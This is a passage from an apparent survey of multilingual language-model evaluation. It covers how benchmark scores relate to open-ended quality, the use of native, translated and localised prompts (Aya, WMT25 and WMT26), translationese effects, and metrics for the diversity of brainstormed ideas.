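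Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, studied three strong open models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Across these six models, Arena ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with scores on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and −0.26 with scores on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' study, which covered a wider range of models, the correlation for the mathematics test MGSM was at least 0.71 in every language.

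With only six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so −0.09 doesn't rule out a moderate positive relation. The six are also really three models, each run in two modes. Reasoning at length raised the test scores a great deal but the Arena ratings little or not at all, which accounts for much of the mismatch.

The error analysis is more persuasive. On MT-AIME24, every mistake that Qwen3's reasoning version made in French, Russian and Thai was a mathematical error, not a misreading of the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese came from missing knowledge. Models' scores on translated mathematics questions also correlated at 0.94 with their scores on an English mathematics test. Such tests therefore largely no longer measure language ability in models this strong.

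Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation instead. The model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts. The share of passages that came back with few errors had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena ratings. Again there are only six models, but the result fits WMT25, where the translation ranking was closer than the puzzle ranking to the open-ended ranking. Translation requires the model to write in the language but not to decide what to write about.

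### Versions of one model

Developers constantly compare two versions of the same model, and this is the hardest comparison to make. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, studied which tests can detect a change in the training data. They tuned each of eight base models separately in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The models came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen1.5 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each language, they used three datasets of equal size: examples that native speakers wrote for Aya, Aya's English examples translated by Google Translate, and Aya's English examples translated by the language model Command R.

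They then ran the tuned models on nine benchmarks. Three were originally written in the test language: TyDi QA, CMMLU and C-Eval. Four were translated from English: XQuAD, MGSM, and two versions of MMLU, one translated by machine and one by humans. The other two were sets of 50 open questions, one native and one translated. Two LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, so a model's total on each set could range from 50 to 250. These are some of the results for Qwen1.5 7B.

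| Test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (native, short answers) | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| CMMLU (native, multiple choice) | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| XQuAD (translated, short answers) | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| MGSM (translated, mathematics) | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| MMLU (machine-translated, multiple choice) | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Open questions (translated, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

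The choice of training data seems not to matter on translated MMLU, but it matters a great deal on XQuAD and on the open questions. A team that tested only with translated MMLU would have concluded that translated training data was good enough.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the difference would grow with the strength of the model, since a weak model gets most things wrong whatever its training data. For each benchmark they computed the gap

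ΔS = S_native − ½(S_Command R + S_Google)

where each S is the score of a model tuned on that kind of data, and then correlated ΔS with S_native across models and languages. The correlation was weak for TyDi QA, CMMLU and C-Eval and very strong for XQuAD and the open questions. They read this as evidence that generative tests are more sensitive to the quality of training data. But S_native appears on both sides, which pushes the correlation up by itself. If native and translated scores varied independently and equally widely, the correlation would be about 0.71 without any real effect. The gaps in the table are better evidence than the correlation.

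They also tested why native data helped. Unlike translated English data, it contains local knowledge and has no translation errors. To separate these two effects, they translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which keeps the local content but adds errors in both translations. On CMMLU, models tuned on this round-trip data beat models tuned on translated English data in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. On TyDi QA, they did better in only six of ten. Missing local knowledge therefore seems to do more harm than translation errors, at least on tests of knowledge. The team didn't repeat this experiment with the open questions, where clumsy wording in the training data would be most likely to show.

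The results on open questions are much less clear than the table suggests. Of the four combinations of question set and judge, only translated questions judged by GPT-4 Turbo showed a large advantage for native data. With Command R+ as judge, native data was slightly ahead on the translated questions for the larger models. Neither judge found any advantage on the native questions. Native data also lost its lead for Llama 2 7B when the team tuned it in eight languages at once, scoring 121.7 points against 126.3 and 131.0. So a generative test can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in multiple choice, but 50 questions and one judge aren't enough to establish that the difference is real.

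In work from 2026, test scores and open-ended quality moved in opposite directions. WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) limited entrants to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and tested them on questions about a supplied passage, summarisation, and open-ended prompts. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes one team's entry, a version of Qwen3-8B tuned for open-ended prompts in ten languages. An LLM judge scored the model from 1 to 5 before and after tuning. Its score rose from 3.60 to 3.88 on open-ended answers and from 3.32 to 3.51 on summaries, but fell from 4.18 to 3.35 on answers about a passage.

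The tuned model did worse on passage questions, which made up about two-thirds of the test set, and in the languages outside its ten, so its average over the whole test set fell from 3.61 to 3.13. A developer who wanted better open-ended answers in those ten languages, but chose a model by that average or by passage questions alone, would have discarded the better model.

Open-ended scores are unreliable, which limits how well anything can predict them. Another entry, *PSK at WMT 2026 MIST* (2026), reports that specialised training improved results on passage questions and summaries, while its results on open questions varied with answer length and evaluation method. The team submitted three systems that differed only in the part that handles open questions. In the Aya study, two human annotators who judged the same pair of answers agreed only 65% to 77% of the time.

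Even a test that ranked every model correctly would not show developers what to fix. The Aya annotators complained that Aya's answers were repetitive, drifted off the subject, and contained grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. An average of 73.9% on four classification tests reveals none of these problems. At WMT25, raters placed Llama 4 Maverick fourth of 16 for naturalness but tenth for following instructions. Its developers could not have inferred from its fifth place on the puzzles that they should work on instruction following.

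## Writing, translating and localising the prompts

A test of how well models write Malay can use native, translated or localised prompts. The choice determines how many languages the test can include and whether its scores are comparable across them. It can also change which of two models scores higher.

### Native and translated prompts in the Aya suite

The Aya evaluation suite, which Singh and colleagues released in 2024, contains both native and translated prompts. For the native prompts, they set aside 250 random entries in each of seven languages from the Aya Dataset, a set of pairs that volunteers wrote for instruction tuning. A language needed at least 2,000 original entries to qualify, so that enough would remain for training. The team chose English, Portuguese, Chinese, Arabic, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba, which differ in script, language family and resources.

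A natively written prompt set depends on who volunteers to write it. Work on Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and Burmese is not among the seven languages. More than two-thirds of the people who registered for the project were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. The project encouraged, but could not require, contributors to write about their own language, literature, history and region.

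WMT illustrates open-ended generation with a French entry from the Aya Dataset, *Quels président des États-Unis ne s'est jamais marié ?* ("Which president of the United States never married?"). A French speaker wrote it, but it is about American history, it has a single correct answer (James Buchanan), and its first word should be *Quel*. The native test set does not include French, but the prompts for its seven languages come from the same pool, and random selection does not favour brainstorming or planning. The grammatical mistake is arguably a strength, since real users often make such mistakes.

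The translated part began with Dolly, a collection of 15,000 English prompts and answers that employees of the data company Databricks had written in eight categories, including brainstorming. Singh and colleagues sampled 500 prompts evenly across the categories. Two reviewers checked them for anything that depended on a particular culture or place, and a third settled disagreements. Singh and colleagues kept 200 of the prompts.

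They rejected a question asking which Australian coast a list of cities lies on, because it requires geographical knowledge, and "Why is NFL football called football when players use their hands mainly?", because it makes little sense to someone who has never seen the sport. They kept "Is art useless?" and a request for a short paragraph on why nobody should own both a cat and a bird. They also kept a question about Denmark's minister for food, agriculture and fisheries, because the prompt included a text with the answer. The choice therefore depended on what a reader needs to know to answer, and a foreign name was acceptable if the prompt supplied the facts.

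This filtering makes the prompts fairer to translate. However, questions that work equally well everywhere can test whether a model writes fluent, sensible Yoruba but not whether it knows anything about Yoruba life.

The team then translated the 200 prompts into 101 languages with NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a translation model from Meta. Its quality varies widely. On a standard test of translation from English, its overlap with human translations averaged 48 out of 100 and ranged from 11 to 70. When the team used NLLB on their training data, they found so many errors in Minangkabau in Arabic script and Standard Arabic in Latin script that they left both out.

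### How a translation can destroy a question

One of the 200 prompts is "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small river fish, but NLLB translated the options into Spanish as *Desanimado o cansado* ("discouraged or tired"). The translated question has no correct answer, so a judge comparing two responses can only assess how well each model handles a nonsensical question.

NLLB translates one sentence at a time, which may explain the mistake. "Bleak or Weary" comes after a question mark. If the team's software split the prompt there, as is usual with NLLB, the model translated the two adjectives without the word "fish" in its input.

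To repair such errors, the team had professional annotators post-edit the prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Spanish, French, Serbian and Russian. In the Spanish version, the options are *Alburno*, the name of a fish, and *Cansado*, an adjective meaning "tired". The question now makes sense, but it has lost the difficulty of the English original, where both words look like gloomy adjectives. Singh and colleagues use the example to show that a correctly translated prompt may still not work the same way in another language.

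They recommend that anyone who uses the machine-translated set also report results on the post-edited or native set. These two sets cover few languages, however, and apart from English only Arabic has both native and post-edited prompts. The suite is therefore of little use for checking how well post-edited prompts can stand in for native ones.

The fish is an extreme case of a common problem. Sant and colleagues, who competed in WMT's 2026 task, point out that translation can invalidate any request that depends on the form of the words, such as their spelling, grammar, rhyme or number of characters. If a prompt asks for a word that rhymes with "cat" and the reference answer is "hat", translating both words into Malay gives *kucing* and *topi*, which don't rhyme.

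One pipeline for building training data decides whether each example in the English Alpaca collection can safely be translated field by field. It accepted 40,672 of 51,760 examples and marked the other 11,088, or 21%, as dependent on language. It rewrites these as new tasks that work in the target language. Some Alpaca examples are grammar or spelling exercises, so a set of everyday requests would probably contain a smaller share of language-dependent examples. Still, a test maker who translates 500 English prompts without checking them should expect some not to work in the target language.

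### Localised prompts at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers wanted questions that people might ask in each country. Kocmi and colleagues object that existing open-ended sets are often translated from English and lean towards coding and mathematics, which are not typical uses of models in other languages. They wrote 100 questions and localised them for 19 combinations of language, country and script besides American English, including Arabic for Egypt, Bengali for Bangladesh, Kannada for India, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic.

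Three of the organisers first wrote a small pool of English questions. They repeatedly gave two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Command A, five random questions from the pool and asked for a new one. People checked and edited the results and mixed them with the originals. The final 100 questions include 35 for creative writing, 25 for information, 23 for brainstorming and 17 for professional writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed these labels and a person checked them. Each question has only one label, although some requests, such as one for company event ideas, could fit both brainstorming and professional writing.

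The organisers put a placeholder wherever a question mentioned something specific to a place, as in "Please suggest an idiom in {language}". In the Icelandic version, this becomes a request for an Icelandic idiom. Of the 100 questions, 46 contain a placeholder. One of the Chinese prompts asks what the reader would change about China's junior secondary school system, and why.

To fill the placeholders and translate the rest, the organisers had four models (DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Command A and GPT 4.1) each produce a version of every question in every language. They also generated a plain translation with Google Translate as a reference, because language models sometimes answer a question instead of translating it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that Aya Expanse 32B often did so in their experiment unless they told it to return only the translation.

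The first filter compares each version with the Google translation by chrF, the character n-gram F-score, which measures how much two texts overlap in short runs of characters. For each length from one to six characters, take every run of that length in the candidate and find the share that also occurs in the reference. The average of these six shares is the precision, P. The recall, R, is the same thing the other way round, the average share of the reference's runs that also occur in the candidate. The usual version of the score treats recall as twice as important as precision:

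chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose Google translates "Suggest five healthy breakfasts" into Malay as *Cadangkan lima sarapan sihat*, and a model writes *Berikan lima sarapan sihat* ("Give five healthy breakfasts"). Everything from *-kan* onwards matches. Ignoring spaces, P is 0.80 and R is 0.73, so chrF is 75. If the model instead answered the request by listing porridge and boiled eggs, its output would share some single letters with the reference but almost none of the longer character sequences, and would score far lower. The organisers discarded every version that scored below 30.

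They also discarded any version more than 50% longer than Google's, counted in tokens. This removes outputs that chrF misses, such as when a model translates the question and then answers it. If the whole text is five times as long as the translation alone, recall is perfect and precision is about 0.2. This gives a chrF of about 56, well above the threshold.

From the versions that survived, the organisers removed the one with the lowest chrF and picked one of the others at random. If none survived, they used the Google translation. Finally, people reviewed the prompts in every language and edited them where necessary to remove anything that sounded foreign or translated.

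Parts of this procedure work against its purpose. Removing the version least like Google's tends to remove the freest one, which a native speaker might have liked best. The fixed threshold is also stricter in some languages than in others. When Kreutzer and colleagues translated prompts into English and back with Google Translate, the Arabic and Chinese results scored almost the same on a trained quality metric (88.9 and 88.5 out of 100), but their chrF scores were 69 and 32. Each Chinese character carries more meaning, so one different word breaks a larger share of the runs. A cut-off of 30 probably rejected good Chinese versions whose Arabic equivalents would have passed.

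All four models used to localise the prompts were also tested on them. Three of them, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, took the first three places in open-ended generation. Their role in wording the prompts probably didn't matter much, because people edited the prompts and the same three models also took the first three places in translation, where they hadn't helped to write the texts. But the organisers could have avoided the question by localising the prompts with models that they weren't going to test.

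The greater limitation is that localisation starts from English. Using a placeholder to change "England" to "Iran" can't produce a question that would only occur to an Iranian. Researchers and two language models thought of the topics in English and judged them suitable for everyone. One example is a news article on the opening of a shopping complex.

### What the 2026 edition changed

The 2026 edition changed both the languages and the kind of request. WMT lists 24 test languages. It dropped Greek, Icelandic, Kannada, Romanian, Serbian and Ukrainian, and added eleven languages, among them Yoruba, Haitian Creole, Marathi, Central Kurdish and Bhojpuri. Bhojpuri was a surprise language, absent from the sample data, which made it harder for teams to prepare. In 2025, every version belonged to a country, but the 2026 language codes specify a script and no country, so the label on a Portuguese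 prompt doesn't show whether it is meant for Brazil or Portugal.

A prompt may now also include extra instructions, such as a word limit or a style. For example, one of the organisers' prompts asks for a summary of a Japanese article in around 20 English words. According to Sant and colleagues, some open-ended prompts also ask for the answer in a different language from the question. The official open-ended score is the rate at which answers pass a set of constraint rules, as decided by a majority vote of three LLM judges. Constraints make scoring easier, because two judges are more likely to agree on whether an answer keeps to 100 words than on whether it reads well. But a dull answer can satisfy every constraint, so the score measures something narrower than the 2025 ratings of naturalness and coherence.

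Sant and colleagues count 2,359 open-ended prompts, just under 100 per language, among the 12,775 prompts in the new test. In the ten languages they targeted, the open-ended prompts are versions of the same 100 questions, so the set keeps the parallel design of 2025.

The organisers released the test set on 14 July 2026 and corrected it the next day because all the English open-ended prompts were empty. This sort of error wouldn't show up in an automated run, since a model will produce some text even for an empty prompt.

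### Other sets of open-ended prompts

The table compares these sets with others that developers can use. The figures for the older sets come mainly from a survey by Kreutzer and colleagues. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are English sets for comparing chat models.

| Set | Prompts per language | Languages | Source of the prompts | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, native | 250 | 7 | Aya volunteers | native |
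| Aya, translated Dolly | 200 | 101 | Databricks employees | translated by NLLB |
| Aya, edited Dolly | 200 | 6 | Databricks employees | translated by NLLB, then post-edited |
| OMGEval | 804 | 5 | selected from AlpacaEval | translated by GPT-4, localised and checked |
| mArenaHard | 500 | 23 | Chatbot Arena users | translated by Google |
| PolyWrite | about 155 | 240 | writing tasks from ChatGPT | translated by Google |
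| MultiQ | 200 | 137 | chatbot users and GPT-4 | translated by Google |
| SeaBench | 300 | 3 | human writers | written and localised by people |
| Sea-MTBench | 58 | 6 | MT-Bench | translated by people |
| WMT25 | 100 | 19, one in two scripts | researchers and two LLMs | localised by LLMs, then post-edited |
| WMT26 | about 100 | 24 | task organisers | parallel, some with constraints |

All the sets with more than 25 languages consist of uncorrected machine translations. Native writing is scarce across the field. Only four of the 21 benchmarks in the survey come directly from texts in the test languages, and two of those cover translation and summarisation. Since the survey, a few more native sets have appeared, such as OpenAI's IndQA for Indian languages.

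Developers have mostly chosen prompts that cover more languages. Kreutzer and colleagues checked which benchmarks appeared in the reports on 14 openly multilingual models. Three reports gave results on the translated Dolly prompts, and one of these, for the EMMA-500 model, used 119 language versions. Only one report gave results on the native Aya prompts, in five languages.

The number of prompts in a set limits how small a difference between models it can detect. If a judge always picks a winner and the two models are close, the 95% margin of error on the win-rate difference is about ±0.20 with 100 prompts, ±0.16 with 155 and ±0.07 with 804. A difference of 0.10 between two models in one language would exceed the margin of error on OMGEval but not on PolyWrite.

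The source of the prompts also matters because it determines their topics. In one comparison on mArenaHard, Kreutzer and colleagues sorted prompts in English, German, French and Chinese by subject. Qwen2.5 7B beat Aya Expanse 8B on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles but lost in every other category. It also did better than Aya Expanse on long prompts and worse on short ones. A set with more puzzles could have produced a different overall winner, even if every prompt was well written.

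### Translationese

Even a correct translation tends to have unnatural wording, which linguists call *translationese*, usually because it follows the grammar and word choice of the original too closely. An English speaker might ask a chatbot, "Could you give me some ideas for a birthday present for my brother?" A literal Malay version is *Bolehkah anda memberikan saya beberapa idea untuk hadiah hari jadi untuk abang saya?* Every word is correct, but few Malaysians would type it. They might write *Boleh cadangkan hadiah hari jadi untuk abang saya?* The translation also specifies an older brother (*abang*), because Malay has no everyday word for "brother" that leaves the age open.

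Many machine translation test sets used to contain source texts that were themselves translations, which are easier to translate than original writing. Kreutzer and colleagues recall that this led to false claims that machines had matched human translators. Test makers now require texts originally written in the source language, and the WMT25 translation task used only such texts.

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) describes a related problem in classification tests. XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that both sentences share in English may become two different words in translation. In Malay, for example, uncooked rice is *beras* and cooked rice is *nasi*, so a premise about buying rice and a hypothesis about eating it would share the word "rice" in English but have no shared word for it in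 Malay.

Models trained on English had learned to treat shared words as a clue to entailment, so their scores fell when translation reduced the overlap. Artetxe and colleagues found that models did better on the translated test when their training data had also been through translation, because they had seen the same kind of distortion. Some of the gains that researchers had credited to better multilingual methods came from this match between flaws in the training data and flaws in the test.

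Translation made the task easier in one of these cases and harder in the other, so test makers can't apply a standard correction. A model trained on a lot of translated text may handle translated open-ended prompts better than the ones real users write, in which case the test would overstate how well it works for those users.

### The round-trip experiment

Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with the native Aya prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish. They translated the 250 prompts in each language into English and back, except for the English prompts, which they translated into Portuguese and back. This keeps the topic and adds translation flaws, like the round-trip translation that Chen and colleagues applied to training data.

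They repeated this with four translators. Google Translate and NLLB are dedicated translation systems, while Aya Expanse 32B and Command A are general language models from Cohere. Two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered the original and the round-trip prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. If translation did no harm, the win-rate difference would be the same for the original and round-trip prompts, apart from noise.

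The table gives the win-rate difference in favour of Aya Expanse 8B. A negative number means that Gemma won.

| Language | Original prompts | NLLB | Google Translate | Aya Expanse 32B | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Portuguese | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
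| Chinese | −0.21 | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Reported average shift | | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Translation quality | | 90.0 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The quality figures are XCOMET scores comparing the round-trip prompt with the original. XCOMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations. The reported shift for NLLB doesn't quite match the table's figures for the five languages, which imply an average shift of 0.08 or 0.09.

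Translation helped Aya Expanse in 15 of the 20 combinations of language and translator. Google Translate, which had the highest quality, shifted the average least. In Chinese, Gemma won by 0.21 on the prompts that Chinese speakers wrote, but Aya Expanse 8B won by 0.16 or 0.20 on the same prompts after a round trip through NLLB or Aya Expanse 32B. Kreutzer and colleagues mark Gemma's lead as not significant, but with 250 prompts the margin of error is about ±0.12, so it was probably real. A developer who tested only with the translated prompts would probably have picked the worse model for Chinese.

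The averages need more caution. If the answers to the original and round-trip prompts are independent samples, the margin of error on the shift is about ±0.17 for one language and ±0.08 for the average of five. The true margins are probably smaller, because both sets have the same topics. By this cautious standard, the average shift of 0.14 for Aya Expanse 32B exceeds the margin, NLLB's is borderline, and the other two could be noise. Most of NLLB's shift comes from Chinese, and without it the average falls to between 0.01 and 0.02.

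Translation quality explains some of the pattern. The two translators that did worst on Chinese, NLLB and Aya Expanse 32B, are the ones that reversed the Chinese result. But quality doesn't explain the Turkish results, which all four translators moved in the same direction by 0.11 to 0.14, even Google Translate, which had a quality score of 97. Perhaps something in translated Turkish that XCOMET doesn't detect affected GPT-4o or the two models.

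Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse 8B is more robust to translated text because it saw more of it in training, as the 2020 work would predict. They didn't test this directly, and their evidence is thin. The correlation between damage to the prompt and change in the answer was higher for Gemma than for Aya Expanse with all four translators, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. Another possibility is that Aya Expanse 32B words its translations in a way that suits the 8B model. That would fit the size of its shift, but not the Turkish results, where the dedicated translation systems had the same effect.

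NLLB's output also included markers for characters it couldn't produce, a cruder fault than translationese. The team left them in, which may have confused the models, but someone preparing a real test would remove them. The round trip also exaggerates the harm to the wording, because it translates the prompts twice and a normal translated test does so once. But it keeps the native topics, so the experiment leaves out the other main fault of translated sets, which is that people in another country chose the questions.

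These were also small models from 2024, and today's translators are better, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for current models. It does show that translation can reverse a comparison between two models of similar strength. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend native prompts wherever possible. They advise teams that must translate to use the best available translator, add post-editing or localisation, and measure and publish the translation quality on a sample of their own prompts.

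### Coverage, comparability and authenticity

Native prompts are the most authentic, but they aren't comparable across languages the way XCOPA's parallel items are. This doesn't matter to someone choosing a model for a Turkish product, because every candidate is tested on the same Turkish prompts.

Measuring how far a model's Finnish lags behind its English requires parallel prompts. Sant and colleagues had an LLM judge score the unmodified Qwen3-8B from 1 to 5 on the 100 questions of the 2026 task in each language. The model averaged 4.49 in English, 3.31 in Turkish and 2.65 in Finnish. Because the questions are the same, their difficulty can't account for a gap of that size, although the judge may be harsher or less competent in Finnish.

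Parallel prompts also have a statistical disadvantage. Ten languages with 100 prompts each give 1,000 prompts but only 100 distinct questions, and an odd question is likely to be odd in all ten languages. Sant and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions, with all their language versions, when they estimated the uncertainty of their results. Ten native sets of 100 prompts each would cover far more of what people ask.

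Machine translation covers many languages at almost no cost, but the translated prompts are only partly comparable. The same 200 Dolly prompts exist in 101 languages, and the translations are much worse in some than in others. If a model does badly in a language that NLLB also handles badly, the tester can't tell whether the model writes the language poorly or the prompt didn't make sense. This problem is worst for low-resource languages, which also have few native prompts and few people available to correct translations, so for many of them a doubtful test is the only one available. Such a test can still separate a model that writes the language from one that can't write it at all, provided that someone who reads the language has looked at the prompts.

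There are about 20,000 translated Dolly prompts in total, but only 200 per language. They are short, so one proficient speaker could correct a language's set in perhaps a day or two, which is much less work than having people rate the answers. A team that cares about ten languages therefore has no good reason to test on uncorrected translations. Correcting the prompts is harder for the 50th or 100th language, usually because a proficient speaker is hard to find.

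## Scoring brainstorming answers

At WMT25, 23 of the 100 open-ended prompts asked for ideas. Human raters read one answer at a time and scored it for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. An answer can score well on all three even if it repeats the same idea several times. Raters could penalize the repetition only under instruction following, and only if they read a request for ten ideas as a request for ten different ones.

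Repetition matters because a person who asks for ideas will use one or two and ignore the rest. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) make this point about product design in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. A bad idea does almost no harm because the designer can discard it, so a list is worth roughly as much as its best entry. Repeating a good idea adds nothing, but a different idea might be better, so the variety of the list matters as well as the quality of each idea.

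The two sets to consider are the list of ideas in a single answer and all the answers a model gives to people who ask the same question. No single user sees the second set.

### The classic measures

Psychologists scored sets of ideas long before chatbots existed. In the Alternative Uses Task, which goes back to J. P. Guilford, participants have a few minutes to list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a fork. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) lists the usual measures: the number of ideas (fluency), the ability to move between kinds of idea (flexibility) and the rarity of the ideas (originality). Using a fork to comb hair, wool and a dog's coat counts as three ideas but only one kind of idea. Many researchers also score usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), for example, has people rate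 uses for originality, surprise and utility.

These measures can produce different rankings. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas for student products under $50 from a 2021 MBA class with 200 written by the 2023 version of GPT-4. To measure usefulness, they asked college-age Americans how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas averaged 46% to 49% and the students' 40%, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas were GPT-4's. But other raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel (41% against 36% to 37%), and GPT-4's ideas were much more alike.

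Automated tests tend to favour variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) criticises most tests of language models' creativity for rewarding many ideas that differ widely in meaning, which is weak evidence of whether an idea is original or would work in its setting.

### Counting distinct ideas and comparing embeddings

To count distinct ideas, a program has to decide when two answers are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, or 71% according to the paper's appendix, so its counts are approximate.

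The program samples k answers to one prompt and goes through them in order. It compares each answer with one member of every existing group, then adds it to the first group that matches or starts a new one. The first measure is simply

distinctₖ = number of groups among the k answers

The second also counts quality. It assumes a user who reads one answer at a time and asks for another with probability p:

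utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × [n₁u₁ + p·n₂u₂ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·nₖuₖ]

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. If p is close to 0, only the first answer counts. Over 90% of the 67 benchmark papers they checked evaluate a model this way.

The other common measure needs no groups. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For n ideas with vectors z₁ to zₙ,

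diversity = 1 − [2/(n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Three of the product ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study were an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap for carrying a water bottle on a backpack. If the book holder and the riser had a similarity of 0.8, and each had a similarity of 0.2 to the strap, the mean similarity would be 0.4 and the diversity would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

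### Ten ideas for a durian festival

Suppose someone in a mostly Muslim village in Malaysia asks two models *Cadangkan sepuluh acara untuk pesta durian di kampung kami. Bajet kami RM3,000.* ("Suggest ten activities for our village's durian festival. Our budget is RM3,000 [roughly US$700].") The table shows Model A's suggestions, translated from Malay.

| Suggestion | New idea? | Fits the village? | Feasible? |
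|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the durian variety blindfolded | yes | yes | yes |
| Cook a giant pot of durian *dodol*, a sticky sweet, together | yes | yes | yes |
| Walk through an orchard at dawn to gather fallen fruit | yes | yes | yes |
| Hold a spinning-top contest | yes | yes | yes |
| Show old photographs of the village in the community hall | yes | yes | yes |
| Have a grower teach visitors to graft seedlings | yes | yes | yes |
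| Auction the best fruit to raise money for the prayer hall | yes | yes | yes |
| Put up a beer tent | yes | no | yes |
| Stage a light show with drones | yes | yes | no |
| Identify durian varieties by smell | no | yes | yes |

Model B writes better Malay, but its ten suggestions, all of which any village could do, amount to three ideas: four food stalls (durian ice cream, durian cakes, satay, iced drinks), three stage performances and three children's contests.

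| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 10 | 10 |
| Suggestions that fit and are feasible | 8 | 10 |
| Distinct ideas | 9 | 3 |
| Distinct ideas that fit and are feasible | 7 | 3 |
| Utility, with p = 0.8 | 8.9 | 3.6 |

The utility score gives each suggestion 10 if it fits and is feasible and 0 otherwise. A rater who averaged these scores would prefer B, and B's more fluent Malay would add to its lead, but scoring each list as a set reverses the result.

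The counts depend on judgment. A villager who already has a stage might count a colouring contest and a singing contest as different ideas, which would raise B's total to four or five. A would still win, but the ranking of two closer lists could change. Judging the beer tent suggestion also takes local knowledge, because nothing in its wording is wrong.

Suppose the next five villages along the road ask model A the same question and receive the same list. Each villager is satisfied, but a visitor who has been to one festival has little reason to go to the next.

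### Sameness in English answers

NoveltyBench measured this kind of repetition with 1,100 English prompts, 100 written for the benchmark and 1,000 taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged the most at 6.74, but its utility score was lower than GPT-4o's (2.81 against 3.27), so many of its extra answers were probably poor.

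Eight of the paper's writers also answered the 100 purpose-written prompts. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Giving the same answer each time is arguably good in a car adviser, since any one person would also do so. It is more clearly a fault when users compete with one another, as the villages do.

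The models did much better when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. In that setting, three leading models roughly matched the eight people. A model writing a list of ten can also see its earlier suggestions, so strong models may well avoid model B's fault but still give every user the same list.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also compared answers across models. They sampled and embedded 50 answers per model to each of 100 English queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another chatbot may not bring many new ideas. In the best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

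A reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the effect smaller than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated queries, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the proper comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

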